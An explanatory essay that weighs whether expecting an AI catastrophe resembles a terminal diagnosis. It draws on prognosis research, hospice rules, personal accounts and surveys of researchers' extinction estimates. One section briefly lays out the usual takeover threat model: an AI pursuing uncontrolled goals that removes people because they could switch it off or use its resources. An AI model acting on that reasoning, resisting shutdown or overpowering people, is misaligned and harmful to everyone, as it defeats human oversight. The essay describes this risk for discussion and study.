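# Why expected AI catastrophe differs from an individual terminal diagnosis

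## What a terminal diagnosis tells a patient, and what palliative care offers

Some people who believe that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably kill everyone, including them, describe their situation as a terminal diagnosis. They look to palliative care, the branch of medicine that relieves the suffering of seriously ill people, for ways to live with that belief. Others object that the comparison misdescribes the danger. To follow the disagreement, it helps to know what doctors mean by a terminal illness, what palliative care teams do for patients, and what people who expect an AI catastrophe think will happen.

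### What makes an illness terminal

A terminal diagnosis is a doctor's finding that a patient has an illness the doctor expects to cause death and does not expect to cure. Medicine has no single agreed definition. *Recognising dying* (Lester, Tavabie and colleagues, 2026) quotes one by McCartney and Trau, which requires that to a reasonable degree of certainty the patient cannot return to health, and that the illness will inevitably lead to death without artificial means of prolonging life.

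That definition contains no date, and some people live with such an illness for much of their lives, so governments deciding who qualifies for help tend to add a time limit. US law defines a terminally ill person as someone with a life expectancy of six months or less. According to the Federal Register (2005), the US government's official journal of regulations, officials clarified this in 1990 by adding "if the illness runs its normal course". In the UK, doctors can use the Department for Work and Pensions' *Send an SR1 medical evidence form* to speed up a benefit claim if the patient has a progressive disease and the doctor would not be surprised if the patient lived for less than 12 months. Scotland sets no time limit for some of its benefits. According to the charity Marie Curie, the illness must get worse over time and doctors must expect it to cause death, but they do not have to say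 how long the patient might live. A patient with about nine months left could get faster benefits in England but fall outside the US definition.

A doctor may be close to certain that an illness will kill a patient but have only a rough idea when. Patients with a failing organ, such as the heart, often deteriorate sharply, go into hospital and recover several times, and Lester and colleagues note how hard it is to tell which episode will be the last.

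### How doctors form a prognosis

A prognosis is a forecast of how an illness will progress, usually with an estimate of survival time. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Understanding Cancer Prognosis*, doctors base a cancer prognosis partly on the type of cancer, its location, how far it has spread and how abnormal the cells look under a microscope. They then look at how earlier patients with that type of cancer fared, using statistics that researchers have collected over many years. A common statistic is overall survival, the share of patients with a given type and stage of cancer who are still alive after a set period, most often five years. Doctors also consider the patient's age, earlier health and response to treatment.

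Doctors can also base a prognosis on what the patient is still able to do. The Palliative Performance Scale runs from 0 (the patient has died) to 100 (the best level of functioning) in steps of ten. A person at 70 cannot do their usual work and walks less than before, but can still look after themselves. A person at 30 is confined to bed and needs total care. In *Prognoses Associated With Palliative Performance Scale Scores in Modern Palliative Care Practice* (2024), Bischoff, Patel and colleagues used the scores that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, had recorded for 4,779 palliative care patients between 2018 and 2020. They matched the patients to California's death records and followed them for up to 30 months. The table gives some of their results for patients in hospital.

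| Score at first visit | Patients | Died within 1 month | Died within 6 months | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 218 | 66.1% | 79.4% | 0.6 months |
| 30 | 277 | 43.7% | 63.9% | 1.5 months |
| 50 | 389 | 21.6% | 46.0% | 9.8 months |
| 70 | 293 | 9.6% | 31.7% | 30 months or more |
| 80–100 | 122 | 4.9% | 22.1% | 30 months or more |

A doctor who meets a new hospital patient with a score of 50 can tell the family that roughly one in five such patients died within a month and nearly half within six months. But the prognosis depends heavily on which earlier patients the doctor counts as similar. Among hospital patients with a score of 50, Bischoff and colleagues found a median survival of 4.7 months for those with cancer and at least 30 months, the end of the follow-up, for those with other serious illnesses.

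The National Cancer Institute calls a prognosis "an educated guess", and doctors are known to misjudge survival times. Statistics about large groups cannot show what will happen to one person. They also lag behind medicine, because researchers need years to see the benefit of a new treatment, so the figures may come from patients who never received today's drugs. Survival is also harder to estimate for a patient who declines treatment, since most studies compare one treatment with another and few compare treatment with none. Despite these limits, the doctor can draw on records of when earlier patients with the same illness died.

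### Palliative care and hospice

Palliative care relieves the physical, emotional and social suffering that comes with serious illness, for patients and their families. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Palliative care* (2020) that 56.8 million people need it each year, of whom 25.7 million, fewer than half, are in their last year of life. Only about 14% of the people who need it receive it. WHO lists the common belief that palliative care is only for the dying among the misconceptions that keep people from getting help.

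A patient can start palliative care on the day of diagnosis and continue it during treatment meant to control or cure the disease, according to the American Cancer Society's *Hospice vs. Palliative Care*. WHO's European fact sheet *Palliative care* (2023) gives chemotherapy and radiation therapy as examples of treatments that can accompany it. Palliative care teams aim neither to hasten nor to postpone death, though other medical staff may be doing everything possible to postpone it.

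Hospice is palliative care for people near death, usually after treatment aimed at cure has stopped. Patients can also receive palliative care without being in hospice or near death, according to NIH News in Health (2023), a newsletter of the US National Institutes of Health.

The difference is clearest in the rules for hospice coverage under Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. According to Medicare's page *Hospice care*, the patient must have Medicare's hospital insurance, and the hospice doctor and the patient's regular doctor, if there is one, must certify a life expectancy of six months or less. The patient must also accept comfort care instead of care to cure the illness, and sign a statement choosing hospice over other Medicare-covered treatment for it. Medicare then stops paying for treatment intended to cure the terminal illness but still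 covers treatment of unrelated conditions, so a man in hospice with lung cancer can still have a cataract treated.

Doctors certify based on their clinical judgment of the illness's normal course. *Certification of terminal illness*, a federal regulation in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), also requires the physician to write a short account of the clinical findings behind the estimate. The account must reflect the individual patient and may not use check boxes or standard language for everyone. The first certificate covers 90 days. A hospice doctor can renew it for another 90 days and then for any number of 60-day periods, but from the third period onward, a hospice doctor or nurse practitioner must first see the patient face to face.

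Some patients outlive the six months. According to Medicare's booklet *Medicare Hospice Benefits*, they can stay in hospice for as long as a hospice doctor certifies that they are still terminally ill. A patient whose illness goes into remission may no longer need hospice, and any patient can stop hospice care and go back to treatment aimed at cure. Patients who leave can return later if they are eligible.

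Medicare pays for hospice only if the patient gives up treatment aimed at cure. Palliative care itself does not require this, so a patient who wants to fight the illness to the end can still receive it.

What palliative care offers, in either setting, comes under six main heads:

- Doctors and nurses give patients honest information about the illness and what to expect, and leave it to each patient to decide how much they want to know.
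- They relieve symptoms, above all pain and breathlessness, for which opioids such as morphine are essential medicines.
- Counsellors, social workers and spiritual leaders help patients with fear and other distress.
- Staff help patients settle their affairs, which can mean practical needs at home, money and legal matters, or written instructions about the medical care they want if they can no longer speak for themselves.
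- Some teams help with legacy work, in which a dying person records memories, writes letters or makes things for the people who will live on.
- The family receives bereavement support, which can begin during the illness and continue after the death.

### What people who expect an AI catastrophe believe

People who expect AI to kill everyone are mostly in ordinary health. Their belief is about AI systems that nobody has built yet, and they usually reason as follows. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, including designing better AI. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and have no dependable way to control which goals a system will pursue once it can act without their help. If a system far more capable than people pursued a goal that conflicted with human survival, people would be in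 its way, because they could switch it off and because they use land, energy and materials that could serve the goal. People would lose that conflict, and everyone would die, either through a deliberate attack or as a side effect of what the system built.

Estimates of when an AI catastrophe might happen range from a few years to several decades. The forecast usually depends on when developers build AI much more capable than people, and people who expect it move the date as their view of technical progress changes. Some of them picture nearly everyone dying at about the same time, while others picture a slower loss of control that ends in extinction.

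P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the usual shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. It is a degree of belief, whereas the percentages in a survival table come from counts of actual patients.

People use p(doom) to mean different things. Some count only extinction, while others include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control over their future. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and permanent disempowerment a further 15% could honestly report a p(doom) of 10% or 25%. Estimates may also cover different periods, such as the next 20 years or all future time. Some estimates assume that companies build AI far more capable than people. Anyone who thinks companies may never build such AI will give a higher probability of disaster under that assumption than without it.

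A high p(doom) alone does not show that a person expects to die. The comparison with a terminal diagnosis fits only if the person thinks extinction is likely within their own lifetime. People who had lost control of their future would still live and have children, so "catastrophe" here means that everyone dies, unless otherwise stated.

### What a terminal diagnosis normally assumes

When a doctor tells a patient that an illness is terminal, both of them usually take five things for granted.

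1. The forecast is reliable. The doctor has examined the patient and knows what happened to earlier patients with the same illness.
2. The patient cannot change the outcome. Treatment may buy time and comfort, but nothing the patient does is expected to remove the illness.
3. Other people will live on. They will grieve, read the letters, inherit the house and bring up the children.
4. One life is lost. The patient's family, town and country continue, and so do the generations after them.
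5. The carers are not dying of the same thing. The nurse who sits with the patient goes home at the end of the shift and expects to be alive next year.

Some patients are exceptions, such as those who leave hospice in remission. But palliative care teams developed their advice, and the comfort they can offer, around cases in which all five are roughly true. The dispute about AI is over which of the five hold when everyone is expected to die.

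## Two views that accept the comparison

People who accept the comparison with a terminal diagnosis do so on two grounds. Some believe humanity as a whole has become terminally ill and that AI is the illness. Others point out that everybody was going to die anyway, so AI makes an old problem worse but does not create a new one. Both groups tend to give the same practical advice, which is to sleep enough, see friends and go on with worthwhile work. They disagree about how much there is to lose and whether anyone can still prevent the loss.

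### Humanity as the patient

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the idea that humanity is terminally ill. The essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Ruby had written a much shorter guide after April 2022, when Google announced the large language model PaLM, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, published a post proposing "death with dignity" as a goal. The short guide told readers to be gentle with themselves, think for themselves and not act rashly. Three years later Ruby still agreed with it, but did not think it was a real answer to the expectation that everyone he values will be dead within a decade or two.

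The best analogy Ruby could find was the feeling of having a terminally ill loved one with an uncertain but small number of years to live. Survival would be quite surprising, and no known treatment works, though a relative who made a heroic effort might find or even develop an experimental one. Ruby then writes that "we are all terminal," extending the illness to himself, everyone he loves, and everyone they love.

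He begins with somebody else's illness, which matters because a patient near death is often too weak to look for a cure, but a healthy relative can read the research, call specialists and ask about trials. People who expect an AI catastrophe are mostly healthy too, so the relative's position fits them better than the patient's.

Ruby's circumstances make the expected loss larger than in most terminal illnesses. He is a transhumanist, meaning he believes technology can free people from ageing and other biological limits, and until a few years ago he thought that he and his family might live for thousands of years. In his version of the analogy, the diagnosis comes shortly after researchers announce the breakthroughs that would have made this possible. He had also become a father the year before, and does not know whether his daughter will reach adolescence. His wife wrote the child a letter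 saying that she could not promise a good world, or one that would last long, but hoped to give her a good childhood. Ruby also cannot take comfort in the thought that the people and things he cares about will outlast him.

In the discussion below the essay, he put the probability that everyone dies at "maybe 90-95%" and added that odds of nine to one feel much like certainty. He gives three main reasons: making very capable AI safe is so hard that people who are not trying hard will fail; most of the people who make the important decisions do not take the danger seriously; and companies that never cared much about safety will find ways around whatever regulation governments pass.

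Many people who are alarmed about AI give much lower figures. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* describes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and put the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of the decade at more than 10%. Doctors would call an illness with a 10% chance of killing the patient very serious, but not terminal. The comparison therefore fits someone who believes what Ruby believes, but fits badly for someone whose estimate is near Coxon's. One reader who sympathised with Ruby's thinking still found the cancer analogy a little odd, because people are trying to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened before.

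### What Ruby takes from the comparison

Ruby refuses any comfort that depends on believing something false. He thinks the danger exists largely because too many people believe whatever is pleasant and convenient, and he does not want to join them. He will not draw hope merely from the fact that "there's a chance", or persuade himself that a weak plan is a good one. He also thinks a person can hold a true belief and avoid its consequences by never thinking about it. He therefore tries not to distract himself from the subject, though he does not try to think about it all the time.

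Ruby also sees a risk in the other direction. People often find a bad outcome easier to bear when it is certain than when it is only possible, and he feels a pull to raise his own estimate just to end the uncertainty. Depression can also make every forecast gloomier. Anyone who adopts the language of terminal illness runs this risk, because "terminal" implies that the bad outcome is certain.

He allows himself painful feelings without fighting them, but he distinguishes this from accepting the situation that causes them, which he still wants to change.

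Much of the essay is about enjoying what remains. Ruby calls enjoying good things now "harvesting" and preparing for later ones "sowing". He gives three reasons to keep harvesting. People need some enjoyment in order to work well. The future may never arrive, and then they would lose whatever they had put off. And someone who stopped having good experiences might lose sight of what the effort was meant to protect. He asks whether someone who lost all but $1,000 of a million dollars in cash in a fire would burn the rest. For Ruby, the last $1,000 stands for things like good meals, music, long drives and time with his daughter.

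He still works on the problem, and describes his aim as "creating space for miracles". He thinks his work will probably not help, but one of his assumptions could be wrong, and he wants people to be ready to benefit if their luck turns. The benefit of a good future would also be so large that even a small chance of it has a high expected value. He thinks a good person would not retire to the countryside at this point, because nobody can be certain enough that effort is useless. But he thinks people should play less and work more when a plan is clearly making progress, and that sacrificing the present makes less sense when nothing seems to be working.

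His wife's cancer taught him something similar. In a companion essay, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), he recalls doing many things during her illness so that, if she died, he would not look back and think of something else that might have helped. She survived and was well five years later. He can imagine the same attitude working for the end of civilisation, although nobody would be left to look back.

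In medical terms, Ruby is describing palliative care alongside treatment aimed at cure, a combination that Medicare's hospice benefit does not cover. He wants relief from suffering now, and he wants people to keep looking for a treatment that nobody has found yet.

His approach to feelings comes from his own reading of several psychotherapies, not from palliative medicine. When he used an AI research tool to look for mainstream advice on grief, including anticipatory grief (grief felt before a loss), he found almost nothing new to him. The exception was a family of models in which a grieving person moves back and forth between mourning and getting on with life, which he thought close to his own approach. He guesses that the wider culture has so little to offer because the main religions promise an afterlife, which makes death less bad. He also came across *How to Live When You Could Be Dead*,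 by a woman who learned at 35 that she had terminal bowel cancer, and liked its tone, but had read only a little of it. He therefore reached conclusions similar to good palliative practice partly independently, which is some evidence that the advice suits people who expect to die soon, whatever the expected cause.

### Other people who feel diagnosed

Other people have made Ruby's comparison in short personal accounts posted online. Within a few months, one person cut their estimate of the time left before very powerful AI by about 20 years. They compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis, both in its uncertainty and in the loneliness of suffering from something that few people around them recognised. They went to counselling, found that antidepressants helped, and held more parties for the people they loved. They also moved their career towards AI and gave all their donations to work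 on reducing the risk of extinction. They kept saving for retirement, which few patients with a terminal diagnosis would do.

Another person wrote that they had started to feel, not just think, that AI might kill them within five years. For some time they had stayed calm by telling themselves that current AI methods would never lead to systems far more capable than people, but over a few weeks this had stopped convincing them. They had nightmares and wondered whether a terminally ill person feels something similar.

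The replies differed on whether to fight. A volunteer for a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, who also thought everyone would more likely than not die soon, said that taking action relieves anxiety. The volunteer had met state and federal politicians who became more concerned as a result. Another person advised detachment. They had known people with untreatable illnesses who made their peace and used the time they had. This person thought a disease that will probably kill but leaves room to fight is crueller in many ways than one that leaves none.

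These accounts come from a few people who chose to write about their distress, so they don't show how common it is. They suggest that the comparison describes a real experience, but not that the danger itself resembles a terminal illness, since a patient wrongly told they are dying can feel the same dread.

### A hospice for civilisation

Another contributor to the same online debate took the medical comparison more literally and proposed a "civilizational hospice". This person asked what would follow if Yudkowsky's forecast were true, without claiming to share it. If nothing could stop the catastrophe, money and effort spent on prevention would be wasted, and it would be better to make civilisation comfortable while it lasted. One example was funding malaria prevention, which saves lives now, instead of research on extinction risks. Ruby's essay does not propose replacing prevention with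 comfort.

The proposal requires deciding when to make the switch, a question Ruby can avoid. Doctors have the six-month rule. The proposed counterpart was the point at which nobody could delay the catastrophe any further, or possibly somewhat earlier. Until then, each year of delay would give about eight billion people another year of life, a benefit no doctor could achieve by treating a single patient. Even someone certain of the final outcome would have reason to put off hospice for as long as delay remained possible.

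A half-joking part of the proposal went further and suggested that a quick extinction by other means might be better than a future in which AI kept people alive in misery. Here the proposal no longer resembles hospice, because palliative care teams do not try to hasten death and hospice patients choose hospice for themselves. Nobody could make that choice for eight billion people, most of whom do not expect an AI catastrophe.

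By 2019, some people who expected climate change to destroy civilisation were already using the language of hospice. Andrew Boyd, who interviewed ecological thinkers for a book about living with climate breakdown, uses "Hospice Earth" for the idea that people at the end of the world are in hospice together and care for one another. Joanna Macy, an environmental activist and scholar of Buddhism whom he interviewed, told people to be useful without knowing whether they were hospice workers or midwives. One critic, who also expected collapse, had no idea what hospice care for a whole planet would mean and thought it arrogant to suppose that people could provide it. Another objected that only industrial society was dying. In this critic's view, humanity would probably survive, and its task was to decide what to carry into a poorer future, such as sanitation, lighting and printed books.

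The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2026), in *Embracing Apocalypse*, makes the most recent case for palliative care on this scale. He had cancelled a talk to activists about averting apocalypse to sit with an elderly relative who was in hospital with pneumonia. At first he resented it, since antibiotics had failed and he could do nothing. Over several nights he came to think that keeping her company was the most substantial help he had ever given anyone. He now proposes that people treat a civilisation facing many crises at once, among them climate change, war and technological disruption, as a dying patient. They would stop looking for the next intervention and turn to their neighbours, their gardens and their children, and check on the elderly after extreme weather.

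But Rushkoff does not expect everyone to die. He thinks that "not necessarily everything" is ending, and wants people to help create a gentler civilisation after the present one. He also recalls a nurse who told his father that accepting hospice did not mean he had to die, and suggests that a majority of people who turned to care might avoid some of the disasters altogether. In his comparison, the dying patient is a way of organising society, and the people caring for it expect to outlive it. If AI kills everyone, no carers survive and no new civilisation follows, so his argument offers Ruby much less than its opening line, "We're all going to die", might suggest.

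Accepting collapse can also lead people to withdraw. *The Hideaway*, an article in the magazine Hazlitt, describes a man named Ben who worried about climate change for most of his adult life and gradually came to believe that collapse was inevitable. He built a combined farm and bunker on thirteen acres and lived there alone with a few rescued pigs. Ben chose solitude while Rushkoff emphasises neighbours, though both start from much the same forecast, so people cannot work out how to live from the forecast alone.

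According to The Hinternet, doomerism, the habit of expecting catastrophe, may be a general condition of our time that attaches itself to one danger after another. People who have it think they are responding directly to the facts, and seldom ask what in their society makes such fear attractive. The move of hospice language from climate to AI may strengthen this suspicion. Doomerism may explain why some people find the terminal comparison appealing, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since a person who has wrongly feared several illnesses can still fall ill.

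### Death was always coming

One reader of Ruby's essay described a shock that was about their own death more than humanity's. About a year earlier, when they were 35, illness and AI news had come at the same time, and they felt for the first time that they were going to die. They had panic attacks for months. Death had previously seemed theoretical, partly because they too had the transhumanist hope of a very long life. They now wondered whether that hope had ever been justified, since it depended on the same technological progress that could kill everyone, and whether they were mourning a future that had never been likely. Ruby replied that the hope had been reasonable, though not obviously so, when there seemed to be many more decades to solve the technical and political problems.

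Most people never had that hope. They have known since childhood that they will die, so much of what shocked this reader is not news to them. For the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer Ozy Brennan interviewed people who expect superintelligence soon and are calm about it. Brennan's excerpt, *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, quotes Matthew Gray, a board member of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, as saying "I was born with a terminal condition," by which he means ageing. He later developed multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system, and counts AI as his third terminal condition. He used to worry little about age-related decline because he expected to succumb to multiple sclerosis first, and he now worries little about multiple sclerosis because he expects AI to kill him before it gets bad.

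Brennan objected that timing matters. Brennan could expect to live another 47 years, according to actuarial tables, and would be upset to learn that only five remained. The interviewees thought this naive, because cancer, a car accident or a nuclear war could always have killed Brennan early. They agreed that the probabilities matter, and that certain death in five years is worse than a 50% chance of dying before the 47 years are up. But they saw AI as a much worse version of a problem Brennan already had, since death had always been inevitable and its timing uncertain.

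If Brennan were certain to die in five years, Brennan would lose 42 of the expected 47 years. If AI had a 50% chance of killing Brennan in five years, and Brennan otherwise lived the full 47, the average loss would be 21 years. The interviewees can accept both figures, because they claim that a person already has some practice in facing the loss, not that the loss is small. Their claim is more plausible for Gray, who has a progressive disease and has had to think about an early death, than for a healthy person of 20. It doesn't help Ruby's daughter, who is too young to have had any such practice and has the most years to lose.

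The blog post *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* treats this calm as suspect, quoting more of the interviews and mocking them. Ben Woden, an operations manager at a fellowship programme for AI researchers, said he would much prefer to "die fighting", by which he meant staying in his job. Duncan Sabien, a writer, said he would rather die having had fun on a trampoline than after crying to the "Moonlight Sonata" on repeat. The blogger thinks these are comfortable people performing a fear they do not feel, because anyone truly frightened does uncomfortable things, such as going to town meetings to stop a data centre.

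One of Brennan's readers had a similar doubt. The changes people had made to their lives seemed mundane for the end of the world, and social pressure in their circles might lead them to overstate how soon they expected it. But the reader also suggested that people might avoid stranger choices because nobody around them was making any, or because a drastic change would do them serious harm if the forecast proved wrong. Holidays and time with children might also be the best things available. Modest changes are therefore weak evidence of insincerity. We would also expect them if Gray is right, since a person who had already arranged life around the fact of death would have less to rearrange.

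### C. S. Lewis and the atomic bomb

The best-known version of this view is a 1948 essay by the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis about living with the atomic bomb. People worried about AI now often quote it, and Ruby reproduces its main passages. If a bomb is going to destroy everyone, Lewis wrote, "let that bomb when it comes find us doing sensible and human things". His examples include praying, teaching, bathing the children and playing darts over a pint with friends. He said a bomb can kill people, as a microbe can, but fear of it need not dominate their minds beforehand. He also argued that his readers were going to die anyway, so the bomb would only make them die sooner.

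He then applied the same reasoning to the whole species. Astronomers and physicists expected the Earth, and eventually every sun, to become unable to support life. If nature is all there is, Lewis argued, human history ends in nothing with or without atomic bombs, and even billions of years are tiny beside the lifeless time before and after. He said he could not get excited about shortening so brief a history. But Lewis believed in God and in a life beyond nature, so he did not think that human lives end in nothing. A reader who borrows his argument without that belief has to accept that they do.

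Ruby admires the passage about sensible and human things as advice to live well and keep a healthy mind. He also likes a later paragraph in which Lewis describes a person who defies a merciless universe and keeps living by human values even though the universe will win. But he thinks Lewis is badly wrong on two points.

One of Ruby's replies to Lewis is that every year of life is precious to him, and he will be upset to lose decades from his own life and from everyone else's. This does not depend on his transhumanism. Doctors and patients act on the same reasoning when they treat a curable cancer in a woman of 30, who will eventually die of something else. Ruby also says that death from old age is not necessary, and faults Lewis for a lack of medical ambition. That reply is much weaker, because no existing treatment stops ageing. Someone who doubts that one will come soon can still agree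 with him about the lost decades.

His other objection is that Lewis writes as if nothing people do affects whether the bomb comes. Ruby leaves open whether this was true of the bomb, but denies that it is true of AI. Even an ordinary person in a Western democracy can press the government, companies and neighbours to act. He says people should spend quite a lot of their time, though not all of it, thinking about AI. Lewis's advice suits a danger that a person cannot help prevent, but it could do harm where many people's combined efforts might make a difference, because people who calmly carry on with ordinary life put no pressure on anyone to act.

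The decades since Lewis wrote show that people can live an ordinary life under such a threat. The Hinternet observes that anyone aged 81 or younger has spent their whole life under nuclear weapons, and that the terror has become part of the everyday background. Getting used to the danger makes it easier to live with but does not reduce it. There were several near misses in the early post-war years, and the essay treats war as a better reason for doomerism than AI or climate change.

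### Where the two views part

Ruby sees AI as having turned a promising situation into a terminal one, whereas Gray sees it as having shortened a life that was always going to end. If somebody proved tomorrow that AI would never kill anyone, Ruby's patient would be cured and could go back to hoping for a very long life, but Gray would still have multiple sclerosis and still be ageing.

This affects which of the five usual assumptions about a terminal diagnosis each view depends on.

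| Usual assumption | If humanity is terminally ill | If everyone was always going to die |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is reliable | Needed, because the comparison fits only if extinction is likely | Not needed for AI, because every person dies eventually without it |
| The patient cannot change the outcome | Needed for a hospice, but not for comfort alongside the search for a cure | Needed for death itself, but not for its date |
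| Other people will live on | Not needed, because everyone is a patient | Needed, though its holders rarely mention it |
| One life is lost | Not needed, because the loss includes everyone | Needed, unless the length of human history does not matter |
| The carers are not dying of the same thing | Not needed, because the carers are patients too | Partly needed, because carers also die but usually later |

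The idea that humanity is terminally ill therefore depends mainly on the forecast. If Ruby's estimate of 90–95% is far too high, the word "terminal" is wrong and most of the sorrow that goes with it is misplaced. He has already given up the assumptions about survivors and carers, and he is grieving partly because everyone would die together, so pointing that out is no objection to his view.

Gray's view hardly depends on the forecast, which makes it attractive to people who are tired of arguing about probabilities. Its weakness is that people have learned to live with ageing and disease in a world where each death leaves others alive, and an AI catastrophe would not. One of Brennan's readers made this objection from experience. They still had problems to solve and results to write up, and took comfort in thinking that people would remember the work after they died. Knowing since childhood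 that they would die had not prepared them to lose that comfort.

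## How reliable the prognosis is

Ruby's claim that humanity is terminally ill is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. Doctors often make poor forecasts too, but they mostly misjudge when a patient will die, whereas people disagree about whether an AI catastrophe will happen at all.

### How often doctors are right

The best-known test of doctors' forecasts appeared in the BMJ, a British medical journal, in 2000. Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont collected survival forecasts from 343 doctors for 468 patients being referred to five hospice programmes in Chicago, then recorded when the patients died. Median survival was 24 days. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was off by no more than about a third of the patient's actual survival, and found that 20% were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. Overall, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor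 of 5.3. Doctors who had known their patients longer did worse, perhaps because they found it harder to expect the death of someone they knew well.

Paul Glare and colleagues found smaller errors in the same direction in a 2003 BMJ systematic review of eight studies, which covered 1,563 forecasts for people with terminal cancer. The median forecast was 42 days and the median survival was 29. A quarter of the forecasts were right to within a week, and 27% were too long by at least four weeks. Patients with longer forecasts still generally lived longer.

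Some doctors, instead of naming a date, ask themselves the "surprise question", which is whether they would be surprised if the patient died within the next year. The UK benefit form uses a version of it. In a 2017 meta-analysis in the Canadian Medical Association Journal, James Downar and colleagues pooled 16 studies of the question, covering 11,621 patients. When doctors said they would be surprised by a death, 93% of the patients survived the study period, usually about a year. When doctors said they would not be surprised, only 37% died, so a patient given that answer is more likely than not to be alive a year later.

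In a 2023 study in BMC Palliative Care, Joanna Droney and colleagues used the records of 98,187 people in London whose clinicians had entered a prognosis in a shared system for end-of-life care. The clinicians were right for 74% of the patients likely to live less than 14 days and 83% of those likely to live more than a year, but only 32% of those with weeks or months left. Many decisions about hospice are made in that middle range.

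These are all errors of timing. Doctors are much better at predicting whether an advanced illness will kill the patient. According to the American Cancer Society, the five-year relative survival rate for pancreatic cancer that has spread to distant organs is about 3%. A doctor who tells such a patient that the cancer will be fatal will nearly always be right, even if the death comes months earlier or later than expected. Exceptions, such as a mistaken diagnosis or an unexpected remission, are rare enough in an illness like this that a family can plan around the death.

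### What a survival curve tells one patient

Even a good survival statistic can mislead the person who receives it. In 1982, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer. According to the medical literature, it was incurable and had a median survival of eight months. Gould's 1985 essay "The Median Isn't the Message" explains why this did not mean he would be dead in eight months.

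Half the patients live longer than the median of eight months. Their survival times can stretch over many years, while those of the other half must fall between zero and eight months. Gould then asked which half he was likely to be in. He was young, his doctors had found the disease early, and he had excellent care. He was also receiving an experimental treatment, so survival data from earlier patients might not apply to him. He lived for another 20 years and died of a different cancer.

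His survival does not prove that he reasoned well, because a few patients always end up in the long tail. But he could reason from a curve based on real patients and from known differences between himself and them. A person who expects an AI catastrophe has neither, and being young or having a good doctor would not improve their chances in a catastrophe that kills everyone.

One of Gould's warnings, against reading a median as a deadline, does carry over to AI forecasts. AI researchers have given 2042 as the year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who treats 2042 as the year they will die makes that mistake, and also confuses a technical milestone with their own death.

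### What surveys of researchers and forecasters found

That date comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest results, published in September 2026, come from a survey it ran in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

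The question people quote most is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts had also asked it in October 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, gives the wording and the earlier averages. The range for answers of at least 10% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the earlier survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

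| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share of researchers who gave at least 10% | 38–51%, depending on the wording | 51%, across three wordings |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2024, 51% gave at least 10%, barely enough to bring the median to that level. Opinion has probably moved less than the medians suggest.

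The answers are also far apart. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. (Mechanize, an AI company whose founders reject the case for doom, sponsored his post.)

Public accounts of the survey often omit half of the question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The researchers' estimates also included futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so their probability that everyone dies can be no higher than the figure they gave, and is probably lower. The median researcher in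 this survey therefore considers human extinction from AI much less likely than a terminally ill patient's death from their disease.

Wording affects the answers in other ways. In the same 2024 survey, researchers gave 2098 as the year by which every occupation would have a 50% chance of being automatable, 56 years later than the date for every task, though the two milestones sound nearly the same. The gap was even wider in the previous round, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The paper adds that people who are optimistic about the field's potential may be more likely to appear in such surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for framing its question around extinction at all. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who has led all four rounds answers that misunderstandings have made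 people underrate the method. The sample could also be biased in the opposite direction. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the venues that AI Impacts used.

The estimate depends at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. In the Harvard study, people attending a public event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. People who attend such events are therefore a poor guide to expert opinion.

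In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting on other questions. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. This question covered only extinction, so it is closer to a terminal diagnosis than the AI Impacts question, but the forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI.

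In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The panels and dates differ, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend. Someone can easily expect AI to cause a disaster without expecting it to kill everyone, since an event with 50 deaths would count.

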